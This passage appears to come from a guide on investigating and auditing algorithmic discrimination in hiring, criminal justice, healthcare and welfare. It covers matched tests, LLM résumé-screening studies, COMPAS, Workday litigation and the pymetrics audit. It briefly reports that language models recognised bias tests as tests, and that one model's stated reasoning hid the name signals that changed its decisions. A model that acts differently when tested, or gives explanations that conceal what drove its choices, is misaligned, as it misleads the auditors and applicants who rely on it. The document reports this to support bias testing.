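The tester should write down the main comparison before sending any applications, as Kline and colleagues did in a public registry. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes an error that can arise in the analysis. In a side test, rewording the instructions seemed to change a racial gap by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black and white names were on different applications. Comparing like with like reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

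During the run, the tester keeps the software version and instructions constant and randomises the order of the applications. The tester can send some applications twice, unchanged, to measure how much the answers vary by themselves, and can also plant an artificial disparity in the data to see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran's analysis recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions, but it couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.

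### A worked example

Suppose a tester sends the warehouse tool 1,000 pairs. In each pair, application A has a man's name and B has a woman's.

| | B advances | B is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A advances | 400 | 90 |
| A is rejected | 60 | 450 |

A advances 490 times and B 460 times, a gap of 3 percentage points. McNemar's test looks only at the 150 pairs with different results. If the tool ignored names, A and B should each win about half of those pairs. The test statistic is

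(90 − 60)² ÷ (90 + 60) = 900 ÷ 150 = 6.0.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce a value of 6.0 or more about 1.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 5.6. The 95% range for the underlying gap is 0.6 to 5.4 points, so the tester can be fairly confident that the name matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

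An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared 49% with 46% would get a p-value of about 18% and miss the effect. Pairing helps because the two applications in each pair share the same qualifications, which removes most of the variation unrelated to the name.

### Language models that screen résumés

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can read résumés, and researchers can test a model thousands of times without involving any employer. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes an influential test from 2024, in which Wilson and Caliskan put 80 names on real résumés and matched the résumés with real job descriptions. The three models they tested favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. The same year, Bloomberg journalists reported racial disparities in how OpenAI's GPT ranked résumés. Both tests used models that are now old, and later tests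 have found different results.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added realistic details about the employer to the instructions. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made models choose between equally qualified candidates. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six ways of asking for a decision and included Indian surnames associated with caste. The table lists their results with those of the three other recent tests.

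| Test | Models | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models | 111 résumés, plus written scenarios | Interview rates up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates |
| Castleman and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | AI-written résumé pairs based on real job descriptions | Models chose white men least often, but GPT-5 showed almost no gap |
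| Gao and colleagues | 14, released from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs per model for race | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points; later models showed no gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction |
| Roy and colleagues | Four | 210 résumés for 14 jobs | Little or no bias from names |
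| Keita and colleagues | Five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each | Average salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |

A gap in favour of Black or female applicants is also a legal problem. A tool that treats names equally can still be bad at picking the better candidate. Castleman and colleagues included pairs in which one candidate was clearly better. When the two differed by a single qualification, Llama 3.3 70B picked the better one only about half the time, mostly because it declined to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one about 90% of the time.

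### Why the results conflict

The instructions can make a large difference. Karvonen and Marks found almost no gap when they gave models plain instructions and a warning not to discriminate. When they added Meta's name, location and public description of its culture, three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when answering only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but a further instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description changed little. These prompts were still simpler than real ones, because most had no detailed job description.

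Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or sex changed. Neither race nor sex appeared in its stated reasoning, so an employer that checked for bias by reading the tool's explanations would have missed all of these cases.

Results can also differ between versions of a model. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 advanced only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. OpenAI's later GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. The researchers describe a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a general trend is weak. The results better support the conclusion that an employer can't rely on a test of an earlier version.

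The tests also covered different decisions. A model might invite more women to interview and still suggest lower pay for them, so Keita and colleagues' salary estimates don't contradict the interview results. Vohra and Ravikiran cite an earlier study in which models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalised them when setting salaries.

Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions as well as the names, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When they gave both versions the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Part of the original gap therefore came from the wording.

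The order in which candidates are listed can matter as much as their names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least as large as any they found for race. Roy and colleagues also found that changing the order of two résumés changed which one a model chose. A tester who always lists the white name first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

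Models can also identify a request as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them one résumé under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time, and 89% of the time they described the request as a test of fairness or bias without being asked. But they also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the fact that the résumés were otherwise identical. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on résumés of varying quality, with the names balanced across them.

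Vohra and Ravikiran's study is the strongest evidence that some recent models treat job applicants alike whatever their names, because the researchers also showed how large a gap they could have missed. Their results for rankings in lending and triage are less certain. They used only 12 basic profiles in each field and mostly switched off the models' reasoning, so the study doesn't rule out the effects of context that Karvonen and Marks found in older models. An employer needs a test of the version it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions.

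### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used it as a paying developer would, through an API, which lets a programmer send data to a company's software and receive the result. They could therefore see the software's direct output without access to its code or training data.

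"Gender Shades" (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) compared the errors that commercial gender classifiers made on photographs of different people, so it was not a matched test in the strict sense. The study used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, all with similar poses and lighting. A dermatologist classified their skin types. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

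The researchers sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. A second test in August 2018 used the same photographs and added two companies. The table gives the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
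|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The timing suggests that naming companies leads them to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the second test. The rates differed because IBM counted only answers to which its software assigned a confidence score of at least 99%. A buyer who saw only IBM's figure would not have known how the software performed on the remaining photographs.

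A company can also improve its results on one set of photographs more than on others. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) found disparities of nearly 3% for Microsoft and nearly 10% for Face++ on pictures of cricketers. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from confirming their identity. The US standards agency NIST found in 2019 that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the software.

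### What a matched test can miss

Suppose the warehouse tool ignores names but penalises career breaks. The same career history gets the same score under a man's name and a woman's name, even though real women lose more points on average because more of them have taken breaks. Matched tests are good at finding disparate treatment, but they can easily miss disparate impact. The tester could vary the career break and measure its effect on the score, but would also need data on how many men and women take such breaks to calculate the effect on women as a group.

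The effect on real applicants also depends on their scores. If having a woman's name lowers an applicant's score by two points and the passing score is 60, it changes the result only for women who would otherwise have scored 60 or 61. Invented résumés can't show how many real applicants are in that position.

An outsider who tests a language model directly doesn't know what an employer has built around it. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring products that parse and match résumés, predict personality and analyse video interviews. The employer then sets the threshold and decides who reviews the results. Sending applications to the employer tests its real settings, but the tester sees only whether the employer contacts the applicant, and can't tell whether the software or a recruiter made the decision.

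Kline and colleagues add that a résumé experiment can miss bias later in the hiring process, or bias against applicants with other qualifications. They think it is unclear whether statistics from such an experiment could be enough to win a disparate treatment case. The results could still help an agency decide which companies to investigate.

### Legal risks for testers

Inventing applicants can break a job site's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, later renamed *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to submit false information to employment websites to test them for race and sex discrimination. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in March 2020 that their plan would not violate the Act. A website could still bring a civil claim (Engadget,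 *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law*, 2020), and courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling (ZwillGen, *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk*, 2020).

The Supreme Court interpreted the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The ACLU, which had brought the *Sandvig* case for the researchers, concluded in its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* that breaking terms of service does not by itself create liability under the Act. Neither ruling permits testers to get around a password, and a company may still sue them for breach of contract or close their accounts.

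Testers who find discrimination may be unable to sue over it themselves. Kline and colleagues describe the legal standing of organisations that test employers as unresolved. Buying access to a service and using it as advertised, as in *Gender Shades*, carries less risk than inventing job seekers, but the tester should still check the contract for limits on testing. These US rulings don't protect someone who tests the warehouse employer's site in Rotterdam.

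## How researchers, journalists and advocacy groups investigate from records

A matched test can't measure how many real people lost a job, a flat or a benefit. To count them, outsiders need records of real decisions, and the records available to them depend on how they obtain them.

| Route | Example | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records request | A Florida sheriff's file of risk scores | A public body's decisions, sometimes its code | Private companies' records, and anything the agency holds back to stop cheating |
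| Agreement | A hospital's patient records | Inputs, scores and outcomes for the same people | Data that other researchers could use to rerun the test |
| Leak | Amazon insiders' accounts of its résumé tool | Abandoned projects and internal doubts | Figures that outsiders can check |
| Complaint to an agency | A deaf applicant's account of a video interview | One person's experience in detail | How often the same thing happens to others |
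| Lawsuit | The applicants' case against Workday | Sworn testimony, contracts, customers' settings | Privileged tests, and whatever the parties seal or settle |

### COMPAS and the Florida arrest records

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in Broward County, Florida, saw it when they decided whom to release before trial. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica used Florida's public-records law to get the scores from 2013 and 2014 from the county sheriff. They matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth, then looked for new arrests within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

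| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, lower score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not arrested again, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Arrested again, lower score | 532 | 461 |
| Arrested again, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher scores among people not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Lower scores among people arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrests among people with higher scores | 63.0% | 59.1% |

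ProPublica based its argument on the two error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied in July 2016 that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Its argument corresponds to the last row, which shows that a higher score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants.

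Both sets of figures are correct. Northpointe's measure suits a judge, who has only the score to go on, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about ProPublica's. The recorded rates of new arrests were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ that much, an imperfect score can't equalise all three percentages.

Because ProPublica published its data, others could check it for mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) describes one. Among people followed for less than two years, the journalists had kept some reoffenders but dropped non-reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45% to 36%. It barely changes the error rates in ProPublica's headline findings, but it lowers the figures in the last row.

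No correction could fill the gaps in the sheriff's file. It did not contain the formula or the judges' reasons, so nobody could count the people who stayed in jail because of a score. The table also counted arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, every percentage in it reflects that.

COMPAS remained in use. Two months after the article, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges could consider the score at sentencing, but it required a written warning that some studies had raised questions about how COMPAS classifies minority offenders.

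### The hospital algorithm that predicted cost

US hospitals use scoring software to decide which patients should get extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates their appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), using a large teaching hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They had the product's scores and, unlike ProPublica, its inputs, its prediction target and each patient's later health.

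The software did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs over the following year about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed the test Northpointe used in its defence. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Because the scores were based on predicted costs, Black patients tended to get lower scores than white patients who were equally sick.

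The researchers then estimated how the error affected enrolment. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. In their simulation, replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until both groups were equally ill at the cutoff raised that share to 46.5%. No hospital has reported such a change.

Changing the target had a smaller but better-tested effect. The researchers trained their own models on the same inputs. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of scores when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. After the researchers contacted the software's developer, it repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess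 to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Even these records leave out illness that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap is probably larger than the study found.

### Welfare scores in Rotterdam, France and Sweden

European journalists and campaigners have mostly investigated welfare agencies, which hold records that freedom-of-information laws cover. In each of three investigations, they obtained a different part of a system, and that part determined which test they could run.

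From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, and investigated people near the top. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model, its training data and the manual, and published the results with WIRED and Dutch partners in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The reporters could change one of the 315 inputs, hold the rest constant and recalculate the score. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch each raised the score. The city had removed nationality as an input, but the language inputs carried some of the same information.

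The reporters had the model itself, so they could run a matched test on it by changing one input at a time. As in other matched tests, some of the resulting profiles describe people who could hardly exist, because a single mother differs from a single man in many linked ways. The training data was also a problem for the city. It recorded only people whom officials had investigated, so the model learned partly from earlier officials' suspicions. The reporters explained the failure of a model that Rotterdam had already stopped using in 2021, after criticism from its own audit office.

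In France the investigators had code but no records of individual decisions. The family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households to choose which ones to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained two old versions of the formula and published them in November 2023. CNAF had refused to release the current version, arguing that cheats could use it. The group ran invented households through the old code. Low income, unemployment and living on minimum benefits raised the score, as did working while receiving the allowance for disabled adults.

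CNAF defends the score by saying that it is meant to find incorrect payments, which are more common where the rules are complicated and income changes often. That may well be true, and an auditor can't disprove it from the code. Testing it would require knowing how often checks found an error in each group. Those error rates would still not settle whether an agency may concentrate its checks on poor and disabled people because it wrote the most complicated rules for them. Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature and Amnesty International France, took that question to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They argue that the scoring is discriminatory and breaks data protection law.

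Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet investigated a Swedish system without access to its code. The social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used the system to flag parents who claimed money for days at home with a sick child, and would not explain how it worked. The journalists obtained outcome data on claims from 2017 that a government inspectorate had already collected. The system had picked some of those claims, and others had been picked at random. From the random sample, the journalists could see how often people in each demographic group made mistakes, and so estimate how many innocent people in each group the system flagged. Their 2024 analysis, which Amnesty reviewed, found that women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree were more likely to be flagged wrongly.

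Försäkringskassan maintained that the system was lawful. The data was seven years old at publication, and without the code, the reporters couldn't rule out that the agency had since changed the model.

### What complaints and settlements add

Advocacy groups look for people a system has harmed and can use the law to demand answers. In March 2025 the ACLU and its partners filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit. She had interviewed for a promotion by video on HireVue's platform and had asked for human captioning. According to the complaint, Intuit refused, and her rejection came with advice to practise "active listening".

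Comparing selection rates would not have revealed that, since an employer may have only one deaf applicant for a job. But a complaint starts with one side's account, and HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment in the interview. Only the companies' records can show whether it did. Even if it did not, Intuit could still be liable for refusing the captions.

A complainant can't force the EEOC to look for those records. Maatman, Brown and Underwood also describe the case of Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Cross sued the agency after it closed its investigations of her disparate impact claim and all others like it. A judge dismissed her suit in November 2025 and suggested that she sue Amazon instead. D.K. is in a better position than Cross because her claim about captions does not depend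 on group statistics.

The EEOC's best-known case involving an algorithm needed little investigation. The tutoring company iTutorGroup asked applicants for their date of birth, and its software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this when she applied again with a later date of birth and the company offered her an interview. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that such a rule requires no machine learning. A model that penalised older people through a dozen proxies for age would be far harder for one applicant to detect.

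A private lawsuit can win both money and limits on how a system is used. SafeRent sold landlords a score for prospective tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who paid part of her rent with a government housing voucher, was refused a flat because of her score, despite a record of paying on time. She and other applicants sued, arguing that the score relied on credit history and did not account for the voucher, which guarantees most of the rent, and that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless an outside reviewer validates the score.

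The settlement changed what landlords see, but, as is typical, no court ruled on whether the score was unlawful. Chien and colleagues searched court records, agency files and the web up to May 2025 and found only 15 legal actions over algorithmic discrimination in the United States, including complaints that no agency had yet taken up. At least six had ended in a settlement.

### The liability theories in Mobley v. Workday

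The housing law that applies to SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, covers many kinds of business. Employment law is narrower. It applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday says it is none of these. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after companies that used its software rejected him more than 100 times. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours, and that his résumé lists Morehouse College, which could have signalled his race.

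The applicants have tried several ways of bringing Workday within the law.

| Theory | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employment agency | Workday finds workers for employers | Dismissed, July 2024 |
| Agent | Employers handed Workday their job of rejecting or advancing people | Allowed, July 2024 |
| Intentional discrimination | Workday knew, or should have known, of the effects | Dismissed, July 2024 |
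| California law | Workday took part in the decisions from its California headquarters | Allowed, June 2026 |
| Direct employer | Workday used the same tools on its own applicants | Struck out, June 2026 |

Mobley added the agent theory after the court dismissed his original complaint in January 2024, according to the law firm Proskauer. The theory matters to every vendor, because a company that merely carried out its customers' instructions would have a strong defence. Judge Rita Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software did more than this, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. But awareness of a disparity was not enough to support a claim of intentional discrimination, according to a summary by the legal research site Midpage.

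The June 2026 ruling widened the case beyond California. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law does not protect people elsewhere who apply for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from California. Maatman and colleagues explain that state law makes Workday responsible for its own conduct, and the applicants need not first prove that a particular employer is liable. If that view holds, a vendor's home state could matter more than the location of the job.

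Lin also let one applicant proceed with a claim that the software screens out ill or disabled people through proxies such as medical leave. She had dismissed an earlier version in March because it contained no facts about how the software did this, HR Dive (2026) reports.

### Who can join the case

A collective action for age discrimination includes only people who choose to join, unlike a class action, which normally includes everyone who fits its definition. Judge Lin approved a preliminary collective of applicants aged 40 and over in May 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applies a low standard, close to whether the allegations are plausible. The order only allows the applicants' lawyers to notify others who could join.

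Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin replied that the main question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40, has the same answer for all of them. When Workday also maintained that it makes no recommendations, Lin pointed to its own description of how Candidate Skills Match rates applicants.

Finding the members was difficult because Workday did not want to reveal its customer list. Lin accepted in a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* that disclosure might harm the company. She therefore proposed that people type in the names of employers they had applied to. They had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview, and more than 15,000 did.

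The day before that deadline, Lin ruled that rejected applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, though two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, had filed a brief supporting the applicants (Law360, *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). In July the Northern District of California refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, so a higher court could still throw out the age claim after years of litigation.

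In September the applicants also asked for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. In November, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday disputed that there is a single system to judge. It said that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also argued that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that any of the features assessed them.

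Some of Workday's evidence comes from the applicants' own declarations, which describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the argument that a long run of rejections indicates biased software, but it doesn't show that the software is unbiased. According to figures the applicants cite, employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications in 2024, or roughly 8 for every 100, so rejection is the normal result with or without AI. A useful test would compare older and younger applicants' rejection rates at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. The applicants can't run this test because their data contain no ages.

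### A claim that needs no disparity

The applicants in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which does not require group statistics. They allege that Eightfold AI gathered personal information about them from unverified sources, without their knowledge, and ranked them by "likelihood of success". They argue that this makes its reports credit reports under the Act. The Act requires disclosure to the person and correction of disputed data, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*.

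If they win, applicants could see the information a vendor holds about them, and future investigators would have files to collect. But the Act deals with accuracy and disclosure, so a vendor could show every woman her correct file while its tool still rejected more women than men.

### Which investigations changed a system

The hospital study came closest to producing a fix, because the researchers could identify the faulty prediction target and the developer could test another one. Settlements have also forced changes. The Justice Department's 2022 agreement with Meta, which Chien and colleagues describe, required the company to stop using race and sex to target housing advertisements and to develop an alternative. The civil penalty was only $115,054, the legal maximum.

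Public pressure may have led HireVue to stop analyzing job applicants' faces. The privacy group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the practice in 2019, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped the feature. The company said facial analysis added little to its predictions, which may also have contributed to the decision.

Records can also clear a company. In 2019 a software developer complained publicly that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they shared their finances. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share a bank account can have very different credit histories, so the gap in this couple's limits was poor evidence about the model. Unlike journalists, the regulator had the power to demand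 the lender's files, which allowed it to settle the matter.

### Biases that leave no file

Investigators can get records from courts and welfare agencies through freedom-of-information laws, so they have scrutinized these institutions more than private employers and landlords, who may make far more decisions. Insurance Journal reports that many job applicants don't know that an employer used AI, so they rarely complain about it.

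Some harms are never recorded in any database. A woman who reads a warehouse job advertisement and doesn't apply leaves no record. A family that stops claiming a benefit for fear of another inspection looks the same in the agency's data as one that no longer needs it. Most files don't record disability, so an investigator with data on a million decisions may be unable to say anything about disabled applicants.

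## Hiring an independent auditor and judging the report

An independent auditor can often see records that no journalist or rejected applicant could obtain, because the audited company agrees to share them. But that company usually also chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides what to show, so a reader has to judge the terms of the audit as well as its numbers.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the warehouse tool's vendor wants an audit that its customers can rely on. The work has seven steps.

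1. Define the question. An auditor can't usefully answer "Is the tool fair?" A better question is whether the current version, at the thresholds customers used last year, passed women at less than four-fifths of the men's rate for any job.
2. Check the auditor's independence. Customers should know who chose the auditor, who pays and when, what else the auditor sells to the vendor, and who can edit or stop the report.
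3. Settle access. The contract should list the records, documents and code the auditor will receive, and say who picks the sample. If the vendor picks it, the auditor needs a way to check the choice, such as a full list of the jobs the tool screens for.
4. Agree the method. Both sides fix the groups, the measure, the minimum group size and the treatment of missing data before anyone sees a result. The auditor should keep the individual tests secret so that the vendor can't prepare for them.
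5. Confirm that the tested system is the one in use. The auditor can rescore some real applicants and compare the results with the scores in employers' logs. If the scores differ, the auditor may have tested another version.
6. Report. The report should give the results for every job and group, list what the auditor didn't examine, and say what the vendor refused to provide.
7. Follow up. The contract should name the person who must respond to a bad result, the deadline for doing so and the date of a retest.

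Payment is the most awkward part of an auditor's independence, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's contract to a more agreeable firm. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions auditor licensing and measures against "opinion shopping" as possible remedies. New York City's rules, the best-known legal definition of an independent auditor, disqualify anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. But they let the company choose and pay the auditor.

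### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor can find out about the warehouse tool | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The impact ratio for each job and, if the auditor can submit applications, whether a woman's name changes the score | Why a gap exists, and whether the vendor left decisions out of the file |
| Data and documentation | What the tool predicts, who is missing from its training data, which inputs could be proxies, and what the vendor says it tested | Whether the software works as the documents describe |
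| The model and its code | Whether the code matches the documents, how the gap changes when an input or threshold changes, and, with the means to retrain, whether a less discriminatory version exists | How each employer uses the scores, unless the auditor also has the employers' records |

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a spreadsheet of decisions, but needs more access to find the cause of a disparity or a better model. Even with access to the code, the auditor still needs the spreadsheet, because a model can pass every test on the vendor's own data but reject women more often among the people who actually apply.

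Vendors worry that an auditor will leak their code. Gerchick and colleagues cite one solution from earlier research, a connection that lets the auditor run any test on the model without seeing its internal settings. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data among the obstacles auditors still often face, along with disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor.

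### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics, the company that scores job applicants on online games, opened its software to researchers at Northeastern University in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published the method and results in 2021. It is a useful model because the researchers also published the contract and the budget.

Northeastern University's agreement with pymetrics set a fee of $104,465 in three instalments. The last was due within 30 days of the project's end, and the final report within 60. The money went to the university as a grant, which added a layer of oversight. All of it arrived before the researchers delivered their findings, so pymetrics couldn't withhold payment if it disliked the result. The researchers had considered working for free, but decided this would set a precedent few other auditors could afford to follow.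 The lead auditor also signed a non-compete agreement.

The publication terms were much the same as in the later study of pymetrics' hiring records. The company had 30 days to review a paper but couldn't edit or block the findings. These terms protect the auditor's freedom to publish, but four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, they contributed to the background and discussion and did not alter the audit's methods or results.

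The researchers received eight notebooks, files that hold the code a data scientist runs to build a model. One was a blank template. The other seven came from completed work for clients:

- pymetrics picked five at random from the previous six months.
- One came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test.
- One came with the data used to train and test its model, and the researchers spent most of their time on it.

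The researchers could read the code behind seven models but had the full data for only one. pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects that year, and it drew the random sample itself. To check that the notebooks matched the live system, the researchers watched an employee build, test and launch a model. They acknowledge that they still had to assume good faith.

The audit asked five questions.

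| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code test the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No, and the training data contained no obvious proxies such as zip codes |
| Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated data about its employees? | The researchers tried and failed |
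| Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | The software did not prevent it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer made it unlikely |
| Could the way pymetrics fills in missing data hide a disparity? | Missing data varied between groups, but other ways of filling it in barely changed the result |

The fourth answer shows why inside access is useful. An auditor who saw only the tool's outputs could not have learned that a data scientist could skip the bias check and still upload a model.

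Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to stated limits, which are large. By agreement, they did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games measure anything that matters for a job, or audit the yearly checks pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

The auditors also tested the claim pymetrics made about its models before launch. pymetrics measured each new model's impact ratio on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players with equal numbers from each racial group and sex. An employer's real applicants can differ from that group. This may explain why the software passed in 2020 even though Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact at many positions in records of real applications.

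*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountability done well. The contract and the openness about scope deserve that praise. But an employer would be wrong to treat the result as proof that the tool selects good workers or treats that employer's own applicants equally. Nobody can repeat the tests on the same data, because the contract required the university to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's end.

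### What HireVue called an audit

HR Brew (2022) reports that HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, hired consultancies to examine its products for bias and validity. Validity concerns whether an assessment measures what the job requires. The Northeastern researchers had left this out, so the stated scope of the HireVue audits was broader.

HireVue called this work an AI audit, and pymetrics used the same term for three months of access to its code and data. Humanly, a chatbot company, used it for an outside vendor's check of its chatbot's vocabulary for problematic language. Kevin Parker, HireVue's former chief executive, told HR Brew that the field had no common vocabulary. An employer comparing the three companies would learn almost nothing from the word "audit" alone. It would have to ask what the auditors could see, which products they covered and whether they were free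 to publish a bad result.

### What New York requires

New York City was the first place to make bias audits compulsory. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. It puts no duty on vendors. The employer or agency must have an independent audit no more than a year old, post a summary on its website, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

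The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score or recommendation alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer itself judges whether a tool meets this test. The warehouse tool would, since it rejects everyone who scores below 60 before a manager opens the file. If the employer gave the score and a manager's rating equal weight, the same tool would fall outside the law.

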